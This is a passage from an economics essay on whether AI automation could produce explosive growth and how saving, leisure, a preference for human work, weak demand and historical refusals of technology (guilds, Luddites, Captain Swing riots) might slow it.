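The loop through the whole economy needs people who reinvest output instead of consuming it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how much they would have to save if AI could do an average American worker's job. To make the test harder, they assumed that technology does not improve. They also assumed constant returns, so that doubling both workers and other capital exactly doubles output. With American figures for output, employment and capital, and the best division of investment between AI workers and everything else, their model gives

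growth per year = 1,262 · *s* / *c*^0.7

where *s* is now the saving rate and *c* is the cost of an AI worker in dollars. At $15,000 per worker, growth is about one and a half times the saving rate. A saving rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary by the standards of Western countries, is then enough for growth of 30 percent.

The $15,000 is a 2023 figure for computing power alone. It rests on the price of Nvidia's H100 chip and on a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Less favorable assumptions quickly raise the saving rate that explosive growth requires:

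- If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produce.
- If chips and other capital lose about 30 percent of their value each year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent. Some East Asian countries have saved that much.
- If every AI worker also needs a robot costing $100,000, roughly the price of an industrial spot welder in a 2015 estimate, the required rate is 83 percent.

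Falling chip prices reduce the required saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years, which would bring the cost of an AI worker to around $6,000 by the end of 2026 and the required saving rate to about 10 percent. The $6,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no company sells a system that can do everything an average worker does, and heavy demand could keep chips expensive. More recently, Trammell and Korinek estimated the number of AI workers instead of their cost. They put the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 at the equivalent of about 10 million researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. Investors have therefore been expanding computing capacity much faster than 30 percent a year, but turning it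 into general-purpose workers would also require suitable software.

Saving less is a powerful brake in this model. If people save half as much, the economy grows half as fast permanently, because constant returns produce steady growth, with no acceleration to make up for the lost investment.

Once technology also makes machines more productive, growth speeds up, and saving would have to keep falling to hold it back. Trammell and Korinek show how far. In the standard theory, a person's consumption grows at a rate of

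(interest rate − impatience) / *η*

Impatience is the yearly discount that people apply to the future. The number *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as someone gets richer. If *η* is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was. With impatience of 2 percent and an interest rate of 30 percent, people save enough for their consumption to grow by 14 percent a year. At an interest rate of 60 percent, it grows by 29 percent.

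To hold consumption growth to 3 percent, *η* would have to be about 9 at the first interest rate and 19 at the second. With *η* at 19, doubling someone's consumption makes another dollar worth roughly 500,000 times less to them. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent acceleration if *η* has any upper limit. To prevent it, *η* would have to keep rising as people get richer, much as participation had to keep falling in the first example.

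People might become sated in this way. Output that grows by 30 percent a year is 190 times as large after 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that growth driven by AI workers differs from growth driven by population, because a larger population brings its own customers. If AI workers do not consume, each human has to consume more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. This makes early satiation unlikely, but it is little evidence of what people would want after that, and nobody has observed a whole population at such incomes.

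Satiation would also have to be nearly universal. If the owners of 90 percent of all capital spend their entire return, and the other owners reinvest a return of 30 percent a year, the reinvestors own half of all capital in a little over eight years. Automation might itself shift income toward people who reinvest, because it moves income from wages to capital, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than those who live mainly on wages. In other models they cite, however, retirees own most of the capital and are eager to spend it, so the average saving rate could rise or fall.

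Investing in research, by contrast, does become less attractive as progress speeds up. An inventor profits only until someone else invents something better. If an invention costs $20 million to develop and earns $10 million a year, it is profitable only if the inventor's lead lasts more than two years. When new inventions arrive faster, leads get shorter and companies have less reason to pay for research. In models built on this idea, automating research may not raise growth at all. In one model, growth falls because AI speeds up one stage of research, which shortens the monopoly that rewards success in another stage.

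Firms' restraint is the closest counterpart to the fertility decline in these growth models, because firms act for private reasons and hold back more when progress is faster. But their restraint limits only research. If AI can also do the work of production, owners can still reinvest in more machines. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then accelerates even when technology improves at a constant rate.

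### Working less

Richer people might also choose more leisure. Labor earns about two-thirds of income today, and in a standard production function with that labor share, halving everyone's working hours cuts output by 37 percent.

Leisure stops mattering to growth once AI can do all the work. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines and people are interchangeable, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Only the number of machines grows. Once people produce just 5 percent of the total, halving their hours reduces output by 2.5 percent, and the machines go on building machines as before. Leisure therefore weakens as a brake as growth accelerates, whereas fertility became a stronger one.

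Working less might even bring automation forward. In another of their models, robots that can do human work exist from the start but cost too much to build until capital per worker passes a threshold. By then, wages are high compared with the return on ordinary equipment. If capital earns a third of income, the threshold is half the price of a robot that replaces one worker. The American figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply roughly $400,000 of capital per worker, so such a robot would be worth building at up to about $800,000. If everyone worked half as many hours, capital per full-time equivalent worker would double, and so would the price firms could pay, to about $1.6 million. This rough calculation leaves out running costs and wear, but scarcer labor clearly strengthens the incentive to replace it.

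### Which loops have increasing returns

In a feedback loop with constant returns, halving investment halves growth permanently, but with increasing returns it only delays the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the threshold between the two cases for the whole economy from two numbers.

The first, *d*, describes production. If people double all the inputs that they can accumulate, output rises by a factor of 2^*d*. With constant returns, *d* is 1. The second, *r*, describes research, and it is smaller the faster ideas get harder to find. If *r* is one-third, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent. Growth is hyperbolic if

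*r* + *d* > 1

For the American economy, the usual estimate of *r* is 0.32. Capital is the main input that people can accumulate today, and it earns about a third of income, so *d* is about 0.33 and *r* + *d* is 0.65. If AI let people accumulate labor too, natural resources would be the main input they could not accumulate. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so *d* would be about 0.95 and *r* + *d* would be 1.27. Growth switches from steady to accelerating when *d* reaches 0.68, which brings *r* + *d* to 1.

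A 2019 book chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included a closely related condition, but its proof contained a mistake. Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a simpler proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced.

Under this condition, a boycott of AI by a fixed group of people only delays acceleration, because it makes the loop smaller but leaves *d* unchanged. If people instead insist that some human labor go into whatever they buy, part of production depends on an input that cannot be accumulated, and *d* falls. This brake gets stronger as machines accumulate, even if nobody's preferences change, because each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. On these figures, inputs that cannot be accumulated, including natural resources, would have to account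 for about a third of income to prevent hyperbolic growth.

Automating research without automating production is usually not enough to keep growth accelerating. At an *r* of one-third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that it raises long-run technological progress from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. Progress would still be rapid for a while as companies pour computing power into research, perhaps long enough for AI to learn to automate production too. Trammell and Korinek also cite much higher values of *r* for some fields, above 1 for software and about 5 for computer chips. Feedback loops within AI research may therefore have increasing returns when research in general does not.

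The table shows the effect of permanently halving investment in the models of Erdil and Besiroglu and of Trammell and Korinek. Where technology improves at a given rate, that rate is 1 percent a year.

| What AI takes over | Long-run growth | Effect of halving investment |
|---|---|---|
| Production, with fixed technology | Steady | Halves growth permanently |
| Production, with improving technology | The growth rate itself rises by 1% a year | Each growth rate arrives about 70 years later |
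| Production, with improving technology and land earning 5% of income | Steady at about 20% a year, compared with 1.5% without automation | Lowers output but not long-run growth |
| Research only, with *r* at one-third | Steady, and dependent on population growth | Lowers output but not long-run growth |
| Production and research | Hyperbolic | Delays the acceleration |

Farboodi and colleagues reach a similar division in a different way, and in their model too the outcome depends on reinvestment. If the amount of capital is fixed, the loop between data and automation is slow in the long run, and people keep doing a shrinking set of tasks because they are still cheaper than machines. If owners can accumulate capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even when additional data quickly becomes less useful and capital wears out fast.

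Explosive growth doesn't require AI to automate everything. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

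In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists report that automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the steady growth rate, and that automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. If so, human reluctance matters most near the threshold. Keeping automation at 8 percent instead of 13 would prevent explosive growth, while cutting it from 30 percent to 20 would only delay it.

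The 13 percent figure is so low partly because, in the model, plentiful AI output can make up for scarce human output. If the tasks people keep are essential, adding more AI workers raises output less and less, and the growth they cause slows. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive in that case if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

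## What growth models say if people insist on human work

Buyers can keep a task away from AI even when AI does it better than any person. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, calls this a preference limit on automation. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, yet human chess has since become more popular than it had been for decades, because spectators care about chess as a human achievement. Similarly, a customer may want a suit that a tailor sewed by hand, and a dying patient may want company from somebody who can feel sorrow.

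Services like these can become weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. Suppose an economy has machine-made goods *M* and human services *H*, both starting at 1, and people at first spend a share *f* of their income on human services. Total output *Y*, measured by what it is worth to consumers, is

*Y* = [(1 − *f*) · *M*^ρ + *f* · *H*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

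The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one good can replace another. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *M*^ρ shrinks toward zero as *M* grows, and *Y* can never exceed *f*^(1/ρ) times *H*. When σ is one-half, the formula simplifies to

1/*Y* = (1 − *f*)/*M* + *f*/*H*

In the table, human services start at 10 percent of spending and their quantity never changes, while machine-made output grows by 30 percent a year.

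| Machine-made output | Total output | Share of spending on human services | Growth of total output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 14% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 0.3% |

The last column is 30 percent multiplied by the share of spending that still goes to machine-made goods. The economy moves from the first row to the third in less than 18 years, and by then growth is back to an ordinary rate.

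Economists call this shift in spending Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four musicians half an hour to play, as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries that have become far more productive, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the table, nobody gets poorer or changes their tastes, but human services come to dominate spending because everything else becomes so cheap.

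In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a large "relational sector" to grow, consisting of goods and services whose value depends on who provided them. He compares this change to the one that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise predicts rising premiums for goods with proof of human origin.

All this depends on σ being below 1. If it is above 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on human services as machine-made goods get cheaper. σ probably differs between services. A refrigerator can't replace a wedding singer, however cheap it gets, but an AI tutor does much the same job as a human tutor. A human service is a weak link only if buyers won't accept a machine-made version of it.

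### How far output can rise before it reaches the ceiling

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how high the ceiling would be if people valued some tasks only when other people did them, and AI made everything else unlimited. The table uses an elasticity of one-third, which they consider pessimistic.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Rise in output if the amount of human work in those tasks stays the same | Rise in output if all displaced workers move into those tasks | Longest possible run of 30% growth |
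|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5-fold | 89-fold | 17 years |
| 10% | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 13 years |
| 25% | 2-fold | 8-fold | 8 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu emphasize the results in the third column, which the last column is based on. Most of the gain comes from people changing jobs. With 10 percent of tasks reserved, removing every other limit raises output 3.2-fold if nobody changes jobs. Moving the other nine-tenths of workers into human services raises it another tenfold, for a total of 32-fold. If the number of people in those services only doubled, output would rise about sixfold. To get the full gain, former accountants and truck drivers would have to become therapists, teachers and performers whom others are willing to pay for.

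Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5 to 10 percent of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7 are more realistic, which would let output rise by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. They conclude that a preference for human work is very unlikely to block explosive growth. But they offer no measurement to support the 5 to 10 percent, and their calculation gives the size of the rise but not its speed. An eightfold rise averages 30 percent a year if it takes just under eight years, but about 5 percent a year if it takes 40.

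They also argue that world output may be the wrong measure to watch. In the first table, machine-made output rises a thousandfold while total output rises less than tenfold. Energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively in such an economy, because buyers of chips and missiles don't pay extra for human work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has questioned whether services that people provide for each other could be a big part of an economy in which AI can do everything else. Such services could be 99 percent of spending, as in the last row, and still be a very small part of physical activity.

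Much of the feedback loop therefore remains even if consumers prefer human work. Measured output may also keep growing faster than the table implies, because it includes investment as well as consumption. If a fifth of all spending goes to new machines, and the number of machines bought rises by 30 percent a year, investment alone adds six percentage points to growth, which is far above the recent growth rate but well short of explosive growth.

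### What seventy years of automation imply about speed

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how quickly weak links disappear. They divide the American economy into tasks that either machines or people can do, and assume that firms choose whichever is cheaper. Because machines improve quickly and people hardly improve at all, most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines.

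Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, lower than Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. Both pairs rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly give values from 0.3 to 0.9. Jones and Tonetti treat those values as upper limits because they include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines. They also note that computers' share of income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect the share to fall like this when something gets cheap but can't replace the things it is used with. Neither the studies nor the computer share measures how readily consumers would substitute other goods for a human teacher or nurse, which is the elasticity that matters for a preference for human work.

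With this elasticity, if cognitive work were a third of the economy and AI did all of it without limit, output would still rise by less than a fifth. This uses the formula from the second column of the table above. Jones and Tonetti get a small number because two-thirds of the economy stays as it was and no workers move.

They also ask what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept getting better at those tasks. At least 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Productivity growth here means the growth in output that additional workers and machines don't explain. This is probably the nearest thing to an estimate of how much a general refusal of automation would have slowed growth, and it suggests that the effect would be very large. But such a refusal is much broader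 than a preference for human workers in certain services, such as haircuts, since it would have left people doing about two-thirds of all tasks.

The 87 percent estimate also rests on uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". By its estimates, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was half as fast as that, the estimated advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss in that case. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57 percent. They warn in their draft that the numbers may change. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a Markus' Academy summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at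 "around half".

For the future, they add a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run two simulations:

- **AI continues the past.** Machines improve as they have in private business generally. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without any acceleration.
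- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the 2040 figure in the faster case to 13 percent.

The slower simulation is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the loop in a single number, and the threshold is 1. For private business the number is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9 percent.

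Reserving even a few tasks for people changes the long-run outcome. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth in the slower simulation eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. The two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so decades of good data could fit both equally well, as with world population in 1960.

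### Whether automation will stay that slow

The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the pace of automation in these simulations. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a long period in which machines took over roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, using data that end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned from one task began to help it with others, but that AI has not yet scaled up enough to affect those data much. It expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. A low elasticity would then no longer hold growth back, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy instead of human labor.

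In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey makes the related criticism that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. One stock of ideas improves every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold production back. The model also has no AI workers that firms can add through investment, and no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

The slower simulation looks too slow for office work, where recent AI systems have taken on longer and longer tasks. The argument that it is also too slow for physical work is weaker, because it depends on a forecast about robot hardware. Neither criticism accounts for people who could use a robot but don't want one. Bayesian Investor concedes that something may prevent automation in dementia care or sports, but thinks such tasks won't be needed for industrial expansion.

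### Tasks AI cannot do and tasks people will not give it

Jones and Tonetti name several jobs that people will probably still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. Rewiring stays with people because robots can't do it well enough yet, and sports do because spectators want to watch people. Kindergarten teaching could stay with people for either reason.

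The model gives each task a number for how productive machines are at it compared with people. The number can be zero because no robot can do the job or because no customer would accept one, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly use one formula for tasks that are too expensive to automate, tasks that people prefer to keep human, and tasks where AI is too unreliable to work without supervision. So a forecast that 10 percent of tasks will stay human doesn't show how much of the slowdown would come from decentralized choices, which could account for all of it or none.

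How long the brake lasts depends on why people still do the work. If machines can't do it, that is a technical problem, and Baumol's cost disease increases the reward for solving it, because the scarcer human work is, the more money a machine that replaces it can make. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) illustrates the delay with an economy in which physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate as cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The inputs are rough guesses, but the example shows how a very large technical gap can delay automation by decades without preventing it.

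A preference for human work gives engineers no such problem to solve, but people have to keep choosing human work as its price rises. In the third row of the first table, the price of human services relative to machine-made goods is 10,000 times what it was at the start. People are about nine times richer by then, so many could still pay. Susskind doubts that many people would insist on a human doctor or judge no matter how much better the machine became, and he thinks people might even develop a taste for work made by AI. He adds that customers often confuse a service with the way they used to get it. For example, people once assumed that preparing a tax return required a sympathetic accountant, but many now use software.

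In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that enough computing power can always make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a perfect AI therapist who never gets tired and knows the patient completely, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from better treatment because a machine provided it. In his model, machines eventually do all "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, but output can grow without it. Output then grows in line with computing power, and labor's share of income falls to zero.

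Restrepo's example is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but not for chess, where a stronger machine is no substitute for a human player. Restrepo could answer that chess is supplementary, since an economy can grow forever without more of it. For a preference for human work to limit growth, people have to refuse the machine version of a service and also keep wanting more of that service as they get richer. Many services meet one of these conditions, but fewer clearly meet both. The best candidates are perhaps care, teaching and companionship.

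Some people also think humans should do certain jobs, such as sentencing criminals, whatever the results. Susskind expects this belief to last only among people who give results no weight. Where it does last, it would probably be written into law, which makes it a different sort of brake from a private choice.

### When automation lowers demand

Customers may also stop buying because they have enough, or because they have lost their wages. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Once machines do both jobs, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

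His numerical version has two groups. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. At first, workers receive 60 percent of income, so the average is 62 cents. People also spend a basic amount of 38 whatever their income. Each dollar spent becomes someone else's income, and total output is

basic spending / (1 − average share of each additional dollar spent) = 38 / 0.38 = 100

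Now AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent, and the average falls to 23.5 cents. Goods are cheaper, but people already have almost all they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output falls by almost half, to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. If basic spending rises by 30 percent, output shrinks only once labor's share of income drops below about 44 percent. If basic spending more than doubles, output grows even when workers earn nothing.

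The outcome also depends on what happens to the money that owners don't spend. In the simple version, it disappears. In the growth models of the previous section, it buys more machines, which rules out a collapse by assumption. Imas considers a case in between, where interest rates can't fall far enough to make all the necessary investment worthwhile. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. If it doesn't, output falls to about 37. Investing that much in new capacity while existing machines stood idle seems plausible only if investors expected new customers or new products.

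Falling wages can also shrink an economy by reducing saving. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save for retirement and their savings pay for the country's machines. At first, longer-lasting software raises national income by 7.8 percent. But old code then competes with new programmers, wages fall by 25 percent, the young save less, and the stock of physical capital drops by 65 percent. Income ends up 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

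Imas considers a contraction unlikely because it would take nearly complete automation, owners who want nothing new, and governments that do nothing for decades. People have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and a public fund that paid dividends to every citizen could replace lost wages. But he expects weak demand to hold growth below what the more optimistic models predict.

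The loss of purchasing power grows as automation spreads, which is one property of an endogenous brake. But workers who can't afford something haven't chosen to refuse it, and weaker demand may even encourage automation. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), local service firms either keep a full team that works with an AI model or let the model replace part of the team. Replacing workers saves on wages, but the full team provides better quality and earns more from each additional dollar that customers spend, so keeping it is most attractive in a large market. When one firm lays people off, they spend less nearby, which shrinks the market and gives the next firm more reason to automate.

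A strong preference for human services would make a collapse in demand less likely. If the owners on Imas's island wanted live music with their fish, they would have to pay the former workers to play, and the workers could buy fish again. The preference would still limit growth, however, by moving spending to services that can't expand quickly.

### If AI systems own property

So far, all final customers have been people. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI systems might one day own property and decide what to buy. Their purchases would then count in world output, and they might not prefer human teachers or waiters. They would also add demand, as additional people do, so limits on how much people want to consume would matter less.

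In the last row of the first table, human customers' purchases grow by only 0.3 percent a year. If AI systems account for a tenth of all spending and their purchases grow by 30 percent a year, total growth is about 3 percent. If they account for half, total growth is about 15 percent. Their share would tend to rise if they reinvested their income while people spent theirs on each other's services.

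A government would have to grant AI systems property rights before they could own anything in their own name. But a company that AI runs for human shareholders could behave much as an AI owner would for a long time. It would buy chips, power and machinery whether or not people had made them, and it could keep its profits to expand. The shareholders could still demand dividends and spend them on human services, whereas nobody could demand dividends from an AI system that owned itself.

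## Historical cases in which workers or buyers refused a technology

Growth models can show how strongly people would have to refuse AI to slow growth, but not whether people keep refusing when refusing means losing money or work. The history of earlier technologies is better evidence on that. The table compares the best-known refusals.

| Refusal | Who refused | What it cost them | Area | Delay | What ended it |
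|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft guilds, until about 1800 | Master craftsmen | Payments to rulers, and loss of trade to other towns | Single towns, or states whose rulers backed the guilds | From a few years to more than a century | Competition between towns, and laws that abolished guild privileges |
| Luddites, from 1811 | Textile workers | Prison, exile and executions | Parts of the English Midlands and North | A few years at most | Troops, trials and a recovery in trade |
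| Captain Swing riots, 1830–1831 | Farm laborers | 19 executions, and exile to Australia for about 480 men | Mostly southern and eastern England | Perhaps 20 years in some districts | Steam threshers, and the departure of laborers for the towns |
| Genetically modified food, from about 1998 | Shoppers, supermarkets and governments | Very little for shoppers, more for some farmers | Most of Europe | More than 25 years so far | It continues |
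| Nuclear power, from the 1970s | Voters, protesters and local governments | More expensive or dirtier electricity | Some countries but not their neighbors | Decades | In places, worries about climate and energy supply |

### Craft guilds

For centuries, anyone in most European towns who wanted to weave cloth or make nails for sale needed a license from the guild that controlled the trade. Guild members were masters, who owned workshops and employed others, so Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* describes guilds as employers' clubs and the opposite of labor unions.

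Many guild masters thought the amount of work was fixed. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who imagined a shoemaker with new tools making 70 shoes a day where others made 20. The writer expected this to ruin one or two hundred other shoemakers.

Guilds forbade their members to use new methods, lobbied rulers to ban them, and boycotted goods and workers from places that allowed them. They used most of these tactics against the ribbon loom, on which one worker could weave many ribbons at once. Most European governments blocked imports of the cheap ribbons that weavers in the Netherlands and Basel made on it. Saxony didn't openly permit the loom until 1765, more than 150 years after it first appeared in Leiden. Rulers cooperated because guilds gave them loans, taxes and gifts.

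Customers were often happy to buy from sellers outside the guilds. In Bohemia in 1662, a count's court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes that the tailors' guild had not made. Guild masters agreed among themselves to resist, and courts imposed that decision on competitors and buyers who would have chosen differently, so guild resistance was not a decentralized choice for most of the people it affected.

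Guild control had gaps. By 1782, 85 percent of cotton manufacturing in Normandy, and all of the province's woolen, paper and glass industries, had settled in small enclaves without guilds. The English towns that mechanized first, such as Manchester and Birmingham, had no guilds either. Where the state kept backing guilds, as in Austria and Württemberg, they blocked innovations well into the nineteenth century.

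Ogilvie concludes that guilds slowed technology on balance. Her later book, *The European Guilds*, draws on 17,384 observations from 23 societies. In a review of the book, de Vries (2019) counts 706 observations about innovation, but notes that the database mixes recorded events with formal rules and the claims of interested parties. He also doubts that weak guilds explain why Britain and the Low Countries grew faster than the rest of Europe, since the two regions differed from it in many other ways. Ogilvie herself claims only that guilds were probably one of several things that held growth back.

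Some historians think guilds were selective about new methods rather than hostile to all of them. In *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, eds., 2008), Francesca Trivellato argues that Venetian silk and glass guilds accepted some innovations and refused others, depending on their competitors and on which members stood to gain. The glassblowers' guild grew from 162 masters in 1674 to more than 250 a century later, although many of them were out of work. Some refusals were judgments about quality. Makers of fine cloth rejected early fulling mills, which pounded cloth to thicken it, because the mills damaged good fabric, but they dropped their objection once the machine improved.

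Even defenders of the guilds accept that guilds often fought labor-saving machines. In *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, Desmet and Parente (2013), citing the same volume, report that these machines met the most resistance, especially during downturns and where guilds had political influence.

### How competition between towns weakened the guilds

A guild could ban a machine in its own town but usually not in the next one. In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) model this limit with two cities. Firms in both cities start with a method that needs skilled workers. A modern method produces more per worker and needs only unskilled labor, but a firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt it.

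When the cities barely compete, firms are too small to recover that cost, so skilled workers have nothing to block. As competition grows, firms get larger, and a single firm could profit from the modern method. The skilled workers then form a guild to block the method. The guild succeeds as long as the industry's profits would be too small to make up for the wages its members would lose. When competition grows further, a city that adopts the method can win enough customers from the other city to cover those wages, and the resistance ends.

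In this model, a bigger city is not enough to end resistance. Households spend the same share of their income on cloth whatever method the weavers use. If the cities don't trade, a firm with machines can only take sales from other firms in its own city, so the industry as a whole has no extra revenue to compensate anyone.

English cities came to compete much more with each other. In 1400, producers had to reach people an average of 93 kilometers away to find as many customers as lived in their own city. By 1800, that distance had fallen to 21 kilometers. Desmet and colleagues also find that counties whose cities faced more competition had more patents, while market size had no such effect. But patents show where machines were invented, not where they were used, so this is only indirect evidence about resistance.

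Shearers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, used lawsuits, strikes and violence to keep the gig mill, a machine that raised the cloth's nap, from spreading in the West of England for nearly two decades. In Gloucester, shearers already used it on fine cloth and were less inclined to violence, so in 1794 mill owners there began using it on rough cloth too. Shearers in Wiltshire and Somerset eventually gave up resisting because they were losing work to Gloucester's cheaper mills. By then, the delay had hurt the whole region. According to Desmet and Parente, resistance to machines was a major reason the West of England lost its lead in woolen cloth to Yorkshire.

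Governments sometimes refused to ban a technology because they feared losing an industry. In 1604, guilds in Leiden asked the city government to ban the newly invented ribbon loom. The city government refused because it feared that ribbon makers would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker.

In their earlier paper, Desmet and Parente had credited larger markets instead of competition between cities. They found that medium-sized Italian cities were the most likely to have guilds between 1300 and 1850, and that the average city had about 45,000 inhabitants when its guilds disappeared. But in nearly every city, all the guilds disappeared at the same time. If they had disappeared because of rising profits, one would expect them to go one industry at a time. Abolition by the state fits this pattern better, and the Kingdom of Naples abolished its guilds in 1821, as France had in 1791. Desmet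 and Parente answer that such laws may reflect the growing power of industry. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that the Italian guilds blocked any technology.

Competition has also weakened resistance more recently. In a VoxEU article, Desmet and Parente describe how American iron-ore mines became more productive after competition from Brazil led unions to make concessions on work practices.

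If competition weakens resistance to new technology, resistance should last longest in trades that sell only locally. Desmet and Parente cite a 1541 census from the Flemish town of Oudenaarde that fits this pattern. Tapestry makers, who sold abroad, had about 30 apprentices and journeymen each. Bakers, tailors and shoemakers, who sold locally under much stricter guild rules, had one or two apprentices. By analogy, refusals of AI would probably last longer among hairdressers or kindergarten teachers than among programmers or translators, whose customers can easily buy from another country.

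### The Luddites

Workers without a guild could still attack machines. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Not all of them objected to new technology. The knitting frames were of a type more than two hundred years old, and the knitters mainly attacked employers who paid low rates or made shoddy stockings. The croppers in Yorkshire, who trimmed cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to stop the machines that replaced them.

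Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the area, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

The croppers delayed the machines only briefly. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) gives contemporary figures for Yorkshire, where the number of gig mills reportedly rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and the number of mechanical shears from about 100 to more than 1,400. By 1817, about a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work, and many of the others worked only part-time.

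The attacks stopped because of better economic conditions as well as force. Desmet and colleagues cite an account in which the Luddites turned against machines after wartime measures cut off trade with France, and stopped once trade resumed. Higher wages and cheaper food also helped. Workers seem to have accepted machines more readily when there was enough work for everyone.

### The Captain Swing riots

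In the summer of 1830, farm laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. The riots spread across much of England and took their name from "Captain Swing", the signature on many of the threatening letters farmers received.

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Laborers had done it by hand in winter, when there was little other farm work, and it provided up to half of their winter income. A worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-driven machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-driven one.

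Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and farming surveys, then compared the locations with those of more than 3,000 riots in 45 counties. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

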